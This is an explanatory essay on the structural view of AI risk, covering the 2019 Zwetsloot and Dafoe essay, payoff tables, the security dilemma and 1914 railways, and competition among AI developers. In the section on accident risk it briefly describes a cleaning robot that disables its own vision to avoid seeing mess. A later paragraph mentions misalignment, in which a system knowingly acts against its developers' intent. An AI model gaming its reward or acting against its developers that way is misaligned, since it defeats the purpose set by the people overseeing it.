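# Incentives as a source of AI risk: the accident, misuse and structure taxonomy of 2019

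## The 2019 essay and the accident–misuse division it amended

Researchers who take the structural perspective on artificial intelligence (AI) risk study how AI changes the situation in which people, companies and states make choices, and how that situation affects their choices about AI. They hold that a technology can be dangerous even when it works as its makers intended and nobody wishes any harm, because it can give competent and well-meaning people a reason to take risks.

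The perspective comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, a non-profit publication on national security law and policy. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale University and a research fellow at Georgetown University. Dafoe was an associate professor at the University of Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI. Some of his earlier research was on the causes of war, and the essay draws more on the study of international conflict than on computer science.

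Governments were working on AI policy that winter. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted nearly 20 national plans and billions of dollars in new public funding. The US Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI, and the Pentagon had asked an advisory body to draw up ethical principles. Canada and France were setting up an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They had announced its mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

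On the day the essay came out, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect American technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It also called for safe testing and for technical standards that would make systems less vulnerable to malicious actors. The order cites rivals as a reason to stay ahead, but it has no provision on whether the rivalry could itself make AI more dangerous, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to ask.

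### Misuse risk and accident risk

By 2019 most discussions of AI risk divided the possible harms into accidents and misuse. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording, which someone could use for political disruption or automated phishing (sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Another is a drone that carries explosives and uses AI to navigate and recognise its target. The techniques behind both also have harmless uses, so the proposed remedies mostly try to keep them from people who would misuse them. For instance, researchers might review a paper for dangerous content before publishing it.

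Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend. The essay's example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. The remedies are technical. Engineers try to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand why a system acts as it does, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not lead to a catastrophic failure.

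The terms "accident" and "misuse" were both in use before 2019. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Its main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. Designers can also choose the right goal and still fail, because it is impractical to check the robot's work often or because the training data were poor. In each case, the fault lies in how somebody built or trained a single system.

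Holden Karnofsky had already gone beyond the two-way division in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. He used the terms "misuse risks" and "accident risks" and added a short third group of "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality. Karnofsky expected to give this group less attention because such harms would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and already have more people working on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of a harm that fits neither category is a greater chance of nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's expectation of less extreme damage.

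Dafoe had also encountered this gap in his own work. A year before the essay, he and 25 co-authors published a long report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only people and organisations that set out to undermine someone else's security. Dafoe and his co-authors left out threats that arise when actors who mean no harm interact, such as when competing groups neglect safety to gain an advantage. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the report. The Lawfare essay addresses roughly these threats.

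The line between accident and misuse was never very firm. Brundage and colleagues described algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups of people unfairly, as an unintentional form of misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it accidental. Either label is defensible because a biased hiring program, for example, involves both a flawed system and an employer who chose to rely on it.

### The last step before the harm

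Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both views tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain that leads to a harm, which is the person who abused the technology in a case of misuse, or the system that misbehaved in an accident. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals.

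The chain of causes is often much longer. After a self-driving car crashes, investigators could stop at the software that misread the road. They could also ask why the company deployed the software when it did, what its managers feared from competitors, and what the regulator required. Each answer points to another place where someone could have lowered the risk. Social scientists would describe these further questions as a shift from agency to structure, meaning the features of a situation that shape everyone's choices in it: the options, payoffs, information, timing and rivals.

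The essay proposed the structural perspective as an addition to the accident and misuse perspectives. A crash can be an accident and also have structural causes, so the three categories can overlap. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author therefore treat structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a fixed list of risks.

Later researchers have kept the division and refined it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, separates accidents from misuse but puts misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, in a third category. Karnofsky had counted systems that pursue the wrong goals among the accident risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, codes whether a harm came from a system's intended use or from misuse. It separately codes whether the harm first arose in the system's own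 output, in the contact between people and the system, or in wider systems such as labour markets and institutions.

The last of these options, labelled "systemic" in the study, resembles structure in name but records where a harm occurred rather than what caused it. The coders assign each incident to a single layer, the first at which harm occurred. So if a wrong output injures someone, the incident belongs to the system's own layer, even if commercial pressure led the company to release the system early. Researchers can use a database coded this way to count the harms that arose in markets or institutions, but not the harms that arose elsewhere and had causes there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint is largely about this second group.

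### Incentives, payoffs and externalities

The essay relies on a few ideas from economics. *Social interactions*, in CORE Econ's introductory textbook, defines a payoff as the benefit a person receives as a result of everyone's actions. An incentive is a difference in payoffs that gives someone a reason to prefer one action to another. *Dominant strategy equilibrium and the prisoners' dilemma*, in the same textbook, uses the example of two farmers, Anil and Bala, who have adjacent fields.

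Insects are eating both men's crops. Each farmer can introduce beneficial insects that eat the pests, or spray a cheap chemical called Toxic Tide. The chemical kills every insect for miles around, including the beneficial ones next door, and leaks into the water both farmers use. The contamination is limited if only one of them sprays, but if both do, they have to buy a costly filter. The numbers below are each farmer's income after costs, with Anil's first.

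| | Bala uses beneficial insects | Bala sprays |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil uses beneficial insects** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anil sprays** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bala uses beneficial insects, Anil gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by spraying. If Bala sprays, his chemical will kill Anil's insects, so Anil gets 1 by using them and 2 by spraying. Either way, Anil gets one unit more by spraying. Bala faces the same numbers, so both spray and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had sprayed.

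Things go wrong because part of the harm from spraying falls on the other man. When Anil switches to the chemical, he gains 1 and Bala loses 2, whichever method Bala has chosen. Bala's loss is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides. Anil ignores this loss when he decides, and Bala likewise ignores Anil's.

The farmers are in a collective action problem, in which each does what pays best for him and both end up worse off than if they had coordinated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity distinguishes this from a coordination problem, in which people want the same thing and lack only information. For example, two friends might go to different churches because each misunderstood where to meet. Anil and Bala already know the whole table, so better information would not help them. Talking might not help either,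 since each would still decide alone afterwards and still earn more by spraying.

The misuse and accident views don't help much here, because nobody is malicious and the chemical kills insects as its makers promised. CORE Econ mentions several things that could change the result, including social norms, a binding agreement, and a policymaker who alters the rules or the payoffs. A charge of 2 on anyone who sprays would be enough. Spraying would then bring Anil 2 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 2, depending on what Bala did, and using beneficial insects would give him a higher payoff in either case.

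The number of people involved also matters. If there are two farmers, both spraying, and Anil stops, the water gets cleaner and their combined income rises from 4 to 5, though Anil's own share falls from 2 to 1. In a valley with a thousand farms, one farmer who stopped would lose a similar amount and barely change the water. Cullity quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought it impossible for a thousand people to agree on a shared project, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. The number of actors and how much each can change will matter for judging the essay's own cases.

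### Two questions about AI and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe organised their argument around two questions. The first is whether AI shifts political, social and economic structures in ways that push even competent, well-intentioned decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. In the farmers' case, the question is what changed when Toxic Tide came on the market. Before that, both men used beneficial insects and earned 3 each. Toxic Tide worked as advertised, but it left them with 2 each by changing which actions were in their interest, an effect one can call incentive-shaping. The essay's main example is nuclear deterrence, and it also touches on cyber operations, monopoly, the displacement of workers and the loss of privacy.

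The second question is whether, conversely, existing structures cause risks from AI, including risks that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. A farmer might spray right up to a stream because he is short of money, but the poisoned water would at first look like the result of his carelessness alone. For AI, the essay's example is the death of a pedestrian in 2018 after a collision with one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the death partly to pressure on the engineers from inside the company and from the market.

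The 2019 essay draws the same practical advice from both questions. Social scientists and historians should join the engineers and ethicists who work on AI policy, and governments should start to think about shared norms and institutions, since some risks cannot be addressed by one company or country alone.

The essay is a policy argument of a few pages, with illustrations but no model or data. It acknowledges that some of the illustrations are uncertain. Its opening example of a technology that did harm while working properly is the role of railway timetables in bringing about the First World War, and it notes that historians still dispute how large that role was. It also says that the plausibility of its nuclear scenario "remains to be seen". It does not estimate how much of the risk from AI comes from incentives. It assumes its most important claim, that in many situations the danger would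 stay about the same if one actor behaved better. The example of the farmers shows that this claim can be false when there are only two actors, so it needs to be checked case by case.

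## How a technology creates risk by changing incentives

Toxic Tide polluted the water and also changed which farming method was most profitable. That second change would have affected Bala even if he had never bought any Toxic Tide.

A technology shapes incentives when it changes what someone expects to gain or lose from their possible actions enough that they prefer a different one. It creates risk this way when the action they now prefer endangers people. The harm comes through that person's choice, though they may never have used the technology themselves. They act on what they believe about the technology, which may be wrong.

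Nearly every useful invention meets the first half of this definition. A cheap umbrella, for example, changes whether people go out in the rain. The second half is the part about risk, and it has to be shown separately for each technology.

### What a technology can change

A technology can change the actions available to people, the payoffs from those actions, what people know about each other, how long they have to decide, and how many rivals they face. Most of the questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave for examining any new technology fit this list, though they did not draw it up themselves. One of the questions concerns "dual-use" capabilities, which have both harmless and harmful applications.

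| Question about the technology | What changes | How a careful actor could come to take a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make defensive and offensive steps look alike? | Information | A state mistakes a neighbour's precaution for preparation to attack |
| Does it produce dual-use capabilities that spread easily? | Available actions, number of rivals | More groups can do harm, so everyone has more to guard against |
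| Does it add to uncertainty or misunderstanding? | Information | Each side plans for the worst case |
| Does it set private gain against public harm? | Payoffs | The person deciding keeps the gain, and others bear most of the harm |
| Does it set safety against performance? | Payoffs, available actions | A company that takes more care falls behind |
| Does it make a competition look winner-take-all? | Payoffs | Second place looks worthless, so a gamble looks better than caution |

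The same answer can suggest more of one risk and less of another. If a capability spreads easily, more people can misuse it, but developers have less reason to race for it because a lead will not last long. The questions are starting points for an investigation, and counting the yes answers would not measure how dangerous a technology is.

None of the questions is about time, which is odd because the essay's opening example depends on it. In that example, railways left governments with only days to decide whether to go to war.

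### The security dilemma

Political scientists had worked out much of this reasoning for weapons decades earlier. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states content with what they have still arm against each other, and sometimes fight, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, by contrast, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

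Jervis began with the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they work together to trap a stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter leaves his post only if he doubts his companions, whereas in the case of the two farmers, Anil earns more by spraying even when he is certain that Bala will not spray.

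A technology can turn a small doubt into a reason to attack, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Two states are in a crisis, and each can either wait or mobilise its army, which in this example always leads to war. If both wait, there is peace, which is the best outcome for both and worth 10 to each. War is worth 4 to a state that mobilises first, 3 to each if both mobilise at once, and 1 to a state whose opponent mobilises first.

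Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to its rival being about to mobilise. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, and mobilising is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. The two are equal when 6(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.75. The state will wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be about to mobilise.

Now suppose a new technology makes it disastrous to be caught unprepared, so that moving second is worth −5 instead of 1. The two options are then equal when 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p*, and the threshold drops to about 0.43. If moving second is worth −15, the threshold is 0.25. Neither government has become more aggressive, and peace is still worth 10. But a level of suspicion that a state would once have tolerated is now enough to make it mobilise. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each must also allow for the other's fear.

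Jervis described the same quantities in words. Cooperation becomes more likely if peace is worth more, if a state loses less when the other exploits its cooperation, if there is less to gain from moving first, if a war that both sides start would be worse, or if each side has more reason to trust the other. He put most weight on how much a state loses when it is exploited. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbour does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

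Two features of weapons and terrain largely decide how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis asked whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and whether, in a crisis, states do better to strike or to wait with the forces they already have. The other is whether anyone can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fixed fort, for example, is recognisably defensive because it can stop an invader but can't be used to invade. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which slowed any army that tried to cross the border by train, including Russia's own.

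Railways come up often in Jervis's paper because governments before 1914 treated them as strategic technology. He quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, that is close to a payoff table. If only Britain built a railway there, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but Britain would at least be no worse off than before. The memorandum recommended building. As Jervis noted, it left out the case in which neither country built. It also described much the same railway as defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did.

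### The railways of 1914

After the heir to the Austrian throne was assassinated in the summer of 1914, the great powers had about a month to settle a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was allied with Russia. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite a well-known interpretation in which the railways made the quarrel much harder to contain.

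Continental armies relied heavily on reservists, whom the state had to call up and equip. Trains took them to depots and then to stations near the border, and they marched the rest of the way. In *War by train timetable*, Ham cites the historian David Stevenson's estimate that France needed 10,000 trains to mobilise its army. So many trains could run on the same lines only if each cleared its stretch of track in time for the next. Holding some back would disrupt the ones behind, so a government had few ways to make a limited show of force and faced something close to a choice between full mobilisation and none.

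Railways also made each day of mobilisation more valuable. The German war plan relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Most of the army would defeat France in the west before the Russians were ready, and then turn east. If Russia got a head start, the plan would fail. Germany therefore had a reason to react to Russian preparations even if Russia meant them only as a precaution.

*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects what the leaders said about delay. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that every day lost in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise, saying that every hour of delay made things worse. The German chancellor thought that falling behind Russia could leave East and West Prussia at Russia's mercy. But the Prussian war minister,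 Erich von Falkenhayn, thought at one point that Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia, since it would still finish sooner.

In Van Evera's account, moving first gives a state an advantage only if it can prepare in secret for a while, the head start changes the balance of forces, and the new balance lets it take or hold more land. Many leaders in 1914 believed that all three conditions held. Russian officials remembered that in 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised troops in Galicia, near the Russian border, without Russian intelligence noticing. They feared another surprise and hoped to spring one themselves. But when Russia mobilised, the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing it to the Russian foreign ministry. Van Evera estimated that governments detected most major secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours, and that moving first could have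 gained a state two to four days at most.

The German plan also depended on a single railway junction. The army had to pass through the Belgian city of Liège and needed its tunnels and bridges intact, so it had to take the city by surprise, before the Belgians could strengthen its defences. This left almost no time for diplomacy between the order to mobilise and the first attack.

While their armies rushed towards each other, the same governments prepared their navies for defence. Jervis pointed out that everyone knew submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would defeat a fleet that attacked a well-defended port. The comparison is useful because the leaders, alliances and quarrel were the same on land and at sea, but beliefs about the advantage of striking first were different.

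### Whether the timetables caused the war

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest version of the railway argument. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes him as saying that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". In *War by Time-Table* (1969), Taylor drew a lesson for the nuclear age from the armies of 1914, which were supposed to deter war and failed to.

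One objection is that the timetables were less rigid than the generals claimed. At the start of August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked Moltke to send the army east, against Russia alone. Moltke told him that this was impossible, because the plans had taken a year to prepare and nobody could improvise the movement of millions of men. General von Staab, who headed the army's railway department, learned of this exchange only after the war and took it as an insult. The military writer Peter Tsouras recounts that Staab published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. Staab had a reputation to defend and never had to carry out the move, so his book doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that the Kaiser may have mistaken one general's judgment for a physical limit.

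A more basic objection is that the politicians were not trying very hard to avoid war. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed a political process that would otherwise have produced a settlement. He finds that the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement. He also argues that military threats and diplomacy could not be kept apart, since the danger of war pressed governments to compromise. The time pressure did not surprise them either. The Russians tried to keep their early measures secret, which shows that they knew how Germany might respond. Trachtenberg adds that the timetable story has always appealed to people partly because it excuses the political leaders.

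Trachtenberg nevertheless accepts that the pressure existed. He criticises earlier historians for treating the German generals' demands as pure aggression when the generals were largely reacting to Russian preparations. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who replies to him in the same forum, thinks that even this gives the mobilisations too much importance. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. If so, neither the railways nor the order in which the armies mobilised would explain why there was a war, though the railways might help explain the speed of the last week.

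Van Evera's explanation lies between Taylor's and Copeland's. He thinks the pressure to move first was real and important but came from a mistaken belief. Europe's armies had convinced themselves that attackers would win quickly, although rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large and growing advantage. He counts railways among the inventions that helped defenders. If the leaders had understood this, they would have known that losing a day or two could not decide the war.

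If Van Evera is right, the railways contributed to the danger through a military doctrine that misjudged them. That is still incentive-shaping as defined above, since the generals acted on the payoffs they expected. But it changes the remedy, because better military analysis might have reduced the danger without any change to the railways. The same could be true of a technology whose power governments overrate today.

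Historians are unlikely to agree on any of this for long, as Jervis predicted in his introduction to the forum, but some more modest claims do not depend on the outcome of the debate. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, holds that railways sped up the competition between France and Germany even if they did not lead directly to war. The leaders' own words show that they thought delay was dangerous, partly because of railway schedules. This is enough for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who use the example to show that a technology can add to a danger while working as designed. It does not show how much railways added to the danger, and 1914 is not a proven case of a war that a technology caused.

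The timetable interpretation of the First World War can be a useful warning even if it is doubtful history. *The Great War*, in The National Interest, calls the interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

### Technology and human choice

Trachtenberg's remark about letting leaders off the hook is one form of a general objection. People invent technologies, buy them and decide how to use them, so saying that a technology "led to" a war or a monopoly is technological determinism, the view that technology rather than people drives history. According to *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019), military historians can adopt this view without noticing.

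Dafoe had worked on this question before he worked on AI, and he described the debate in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some scholars of the 1960s to 1980s wrote about technology as if it had a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied individual inventions closely and found competing ideas, many dead ends, and no predetermined outcome, even for the bicycle. They also had a moral worry that if people talked about a technology as inevitable, citizens would stop asking whether they wanted it.

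The department where Dafoe began his doctorate was a centre of this school, and people there told him that nobody serious believed in determinism. He thought they were right about individual decisions but couldn't explain long-run patterns, such as the worldwide adoption of more and more powerful tools. He attributed these patterns to competition, and answered the well-known objection that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology for as long as its rivals do. Once one rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the others have to follow or lose resources to that rival.

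Dafoe's main case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from the early 17th century, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan did without modern firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could sail against the wind, demonstrated what his cannons could do to the shore, and promised to return the following year with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's choice to do without the technology was real, but it lasted only until other countries were able and willing to end it.

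The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. That fits Dafoe's theory, since the sea weakened the competition, but it also makes Japan an unusual case. Dafoe conceded that most other cases are less clear, because governments usually adapt to a threat long before any warships arrive. An observer then sees only officials who believe in modernisation or national greatness, and could reasonably conclude that ideology is driving the change. Milner and Solstad offer some independent support for the theory in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that stronger competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption.

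The determinism objection is weaker against a claim that technology changes incentives than against a claim that it makes an outcome inevitable, because only people who have a choice can have incentives. Saying that railways changed the incentives of Moltke and Joffre means that one of their options had come to look much worse, but that both men still chose and can be responsible for what they did.

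The objection does show how the argument is often abused, though. Someone who says "our competitors left us no choice" is making a claim about how much they would have lost by holding back, and that loss varies enormously. Restraint would have exposed Japan to bombardment in the 1850s, while a company that waits another month before releasing a product may lose a few customers. Dafoe himself accepted in the interview that military competition has declined in the modern era and constrains countries less than it used to. Anyone who blames competition for a risky decision should therefore be able to say roughly what they would have lost by making the safer choice.

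### Cyber operations, monopoly, jobs and privacy

In nuclear deterrence, the danger is that a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also briefly describe four other ways AI might do structural harm, which work quite differently from one another.

Cyber operations most closely resemble the situation in 1914. States break into each other's networks partly to learn what the other side is planning, and the victim often cannot tell whether an intruder is there to watch or to prepare an attack. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that many people worried AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders. Fear of a rival would then give states a stronger reason to break in early and escalate quickly in a crisis.

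Whether AI favours attackers is an empirical question, and Jervis's two questions help to make it precise: how much must a defender spend to offset a given amount of spending on attack, and does a state in a crisis gain much by breaking in before its rival does? A rise in the number of cyberattacks would not answer either question, since it could come from criminals using AI to steal money. That is misuse, and the criminals are not motivated by fear that their victims will attack first. A tool that finds flaws in software can be used by the software's owner as well as by intruders, so which side it favours depends on whether owners can repair flaws faster than intruders can exploit them.

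Privacy is mainly a problem of externalities. AI makes it easier to collect, distribute and sell data. A company that sells a person's data keeps the revenue, while that person bears most of the harm if the data reach an employer or a thief. Competition can make this worse, since a company that refuses to sell data gives up income that its rivals earn. But a company with no rivals would have the same reason to sell. Governments also collect a great deal of data about their citizens without facing market competition.

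The loss of jobs is a simple effect of prices. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $25, the employer keeps the worker. If the machine's price falls to $15, the employer has a reason to switch even without a rival, although competition will speed up the decision. The worker's loss also differs from Bala's. When Anil sprays, the two farmers together end up with less. When the machine replaces the worker, the work costs less, and the employer or the customers may gain more than the worker loses. The worker can still suffer badly, and a society may well decide to prevent or compensate the loss, but the employer and the worker are not stuck in a situation that leaves both worse off.

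Changes in costs can also lead to monopoly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which means that a company's average costs fall as it grows. Suppose an AI system costs $100 million a year to develop and another $1 for each user. A company with 10 million users has to charge each of them $11 a year to break even, while one with 100 million users has to charge $2. The larger company can undercut the smaller one until it leaves the market, then raise its prices once it has no competitor. Companies that expect this outcome have a reason to race for the lead in a winner-take-all competition.

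Cyber escalation requires a rival, monopoly requires one at the outset, and the other two harms can occur without any. Yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute all four to changes in the environment in which people "interact and compete", which suggests that competition is always involved. An agreement between competitors could greatly reduce the risk of cyber escalation, but it would do little for a worker whose employer has found a cheaper machine.

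### The combustion engine and the limits of incentives

In 2020 Dafoe gave the combustion engine as another example of structural risk. He listed among its harms urban sprawl, strategic bombers, climate change, and blitzkrieg, the fast armoured warfare with which Germany overran France in 1940. He wrote that it is hard to blame any of these on the negligence or malice of one person or group.

Blitzkrieg is not a convincing example of structural risk. According to Jervis, Britain and France in the 1930s expected defence to dominate and would have been content behind their fortifications, but Germany put money and thought into tanks and tactics because it wanted to break the stalemate. Engines changed incentives by making aggression more likely to succeed, but the harm still required a government that wanted to conquer its neighbours. Misuse therefore describes blitzkrieg at least as well as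 structure does.

Strategic bombers show how a technology can create risk by changing incentives. Many of them are easy to destroy on the ground, so a state that fears an attack has a reason to launch them early, even if it would rather not fight. Incentives also contribute to climate change, a very large externality, because each driver gets the benefit of a journey but shares the damage with everyone else.

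Urban sprawl is harder to explain by incentives alone. Cars gave families a reason to live far from work, but the houses and roads built for them also limit the choices of people who come later. Dafoe noted in his 80,000 Hours interview that once a city has spread out, it is hard to give it a dense, walkable centre. Somebody who grows up there and drives everywhere is responding to incentives created by other people's decisions decades earlier, which would be expensive to reverse.

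Dafoe also had in mind harms that are diffuse, uncertain and delayed, and institutions that are slow to deal with them. These are structural risks because they concern what people know and when, but they are not always problems of incentives. A ruler who had no rivals and cared about everyone equally could still have filled a country with cars in 1910 without knowing how the exhaust would affect the climate. A petrol tax would have corrected drivers' incentives, but hardly anyone at the time had a reason to propose one.

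## Telling structural causes from the faults of one person or system

No particular person caused urban sprawl, but most harms have a person or a machine near the end of the causal chain whose different behaviour would have prevented them. Anyone who attributes such a harm to structure has to explain why changing that person or machine would not be enough.

### The changed-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe pose a counterfactual question, asking whether the risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved better. One can call this the changed-agent test.

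According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the older misuse and accident perspectives both assume that changing one person's behaviour could make the harm much less likely. In cases of misuse, this means changing a malicious person's motives or incentives, or cutting off their access to the technology. In accidents, it means the engineer being more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". If they are right, policy in those situations has to change the behaviour of many people together.

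Incentives play a role in both structural causes and individual faults, since a prison sentence for fraud is also an incentive. The two differ in how many people have to change.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche. Asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off. Whittlestone and Sam Clarke explain that many people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it would mean stopping every one of them.

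Suppose 100 skiers cross a slope and each has an independent 3% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one skier stays at home, it is still about 95%. If the slope were gentler and each skier's chance fell to 0.3%, the chance of an avalanche would drop to about 26%. But with only two skiers on the original slope, the risk is about 6%, and keeping one at home roughly halves it.

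Unlike skiers, companies react to one another. A skier who stays at home doesn't make anyone else ski more dangerously, but a company that withdraws a product may lose its customers to a less careful rival. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this kind of situation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls a process robust if it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic if it matters little who carries out which step.

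Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person at the front can change along the way. He adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Likewise, a company might accept a rule that also slows all its competitors, but refuse to slow down alone.

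### Equal competitors, a leader and a duty officer

The test works best where there are many similar competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Because the signatories know these companies from the inside, the statement is good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence that one company's restraint would achieve nothing.

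Either claim can be true without the other. Anil had a reason to spray, but the water would have become cleaner if he had stopped. A skier may have no strong reason to cross the slope, but staying at home hardly lowers the chance of an avalanche. Both claims are true of the valley with a thousand farms. A full structural argument about AI companies needs evidence for both.

The test's answer also depends on whose behaviour changes, which the phrase "one agent" leaves open. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth of similar size, which is careless, has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 5.9% a year. If one of the careful developers shuts down, the risk is still about 5.8%. If the careless one adopts the others' standards, the risk falls to about 1%.

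The structural reply is that if carelessness wins customers, another company will soon become the careless one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles like producer and consumer explain the outcome in these cases better than particular firms do. How quickly somebody fills a vacant role is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a market with three companies and one with three hundred.

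Suppose one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and its rivals work independently. If it pauses for three months, the world's most advanced AI arrives three months later than it would have. If it pauses for two years, its rivals overtake it after one, so a pause can't delay the most advanced AI by longer than the developer's lead.

Restraint by a leader can achieve more if its followers depend on that leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The argument is about a whole country's companies, but it would apply just as well to a single leader that everyone copies.

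Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on the actors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and on the societies that govern it. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

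Amodei and Lifland agree that choices matter, but disagree about how much one company's or country's choices can achieve. This suggests that the test should measure how much one actor's choices change the risk. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for its own AI research. In the model from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a wait of that length delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 37 days. Someone who believes that safety needs several more years of work would say that this delay leaves the risk about the same.

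The test is hardest to apply to a single official who can stop a launch, because the result depends on the period over which the risk is measured. In a hypothetical nuclear-armed state, the warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year. Twenty officers take turns on duty, and each has a 1% chance of believing the alarm, in which case the state launches its missiles. If one of the twenty became perfectly sceptical, the yearly risk would fall only from 1% to 0.95%. But if the officer on duty on the night of the alarm were perfectly sceptical, the risk that night would be zero.

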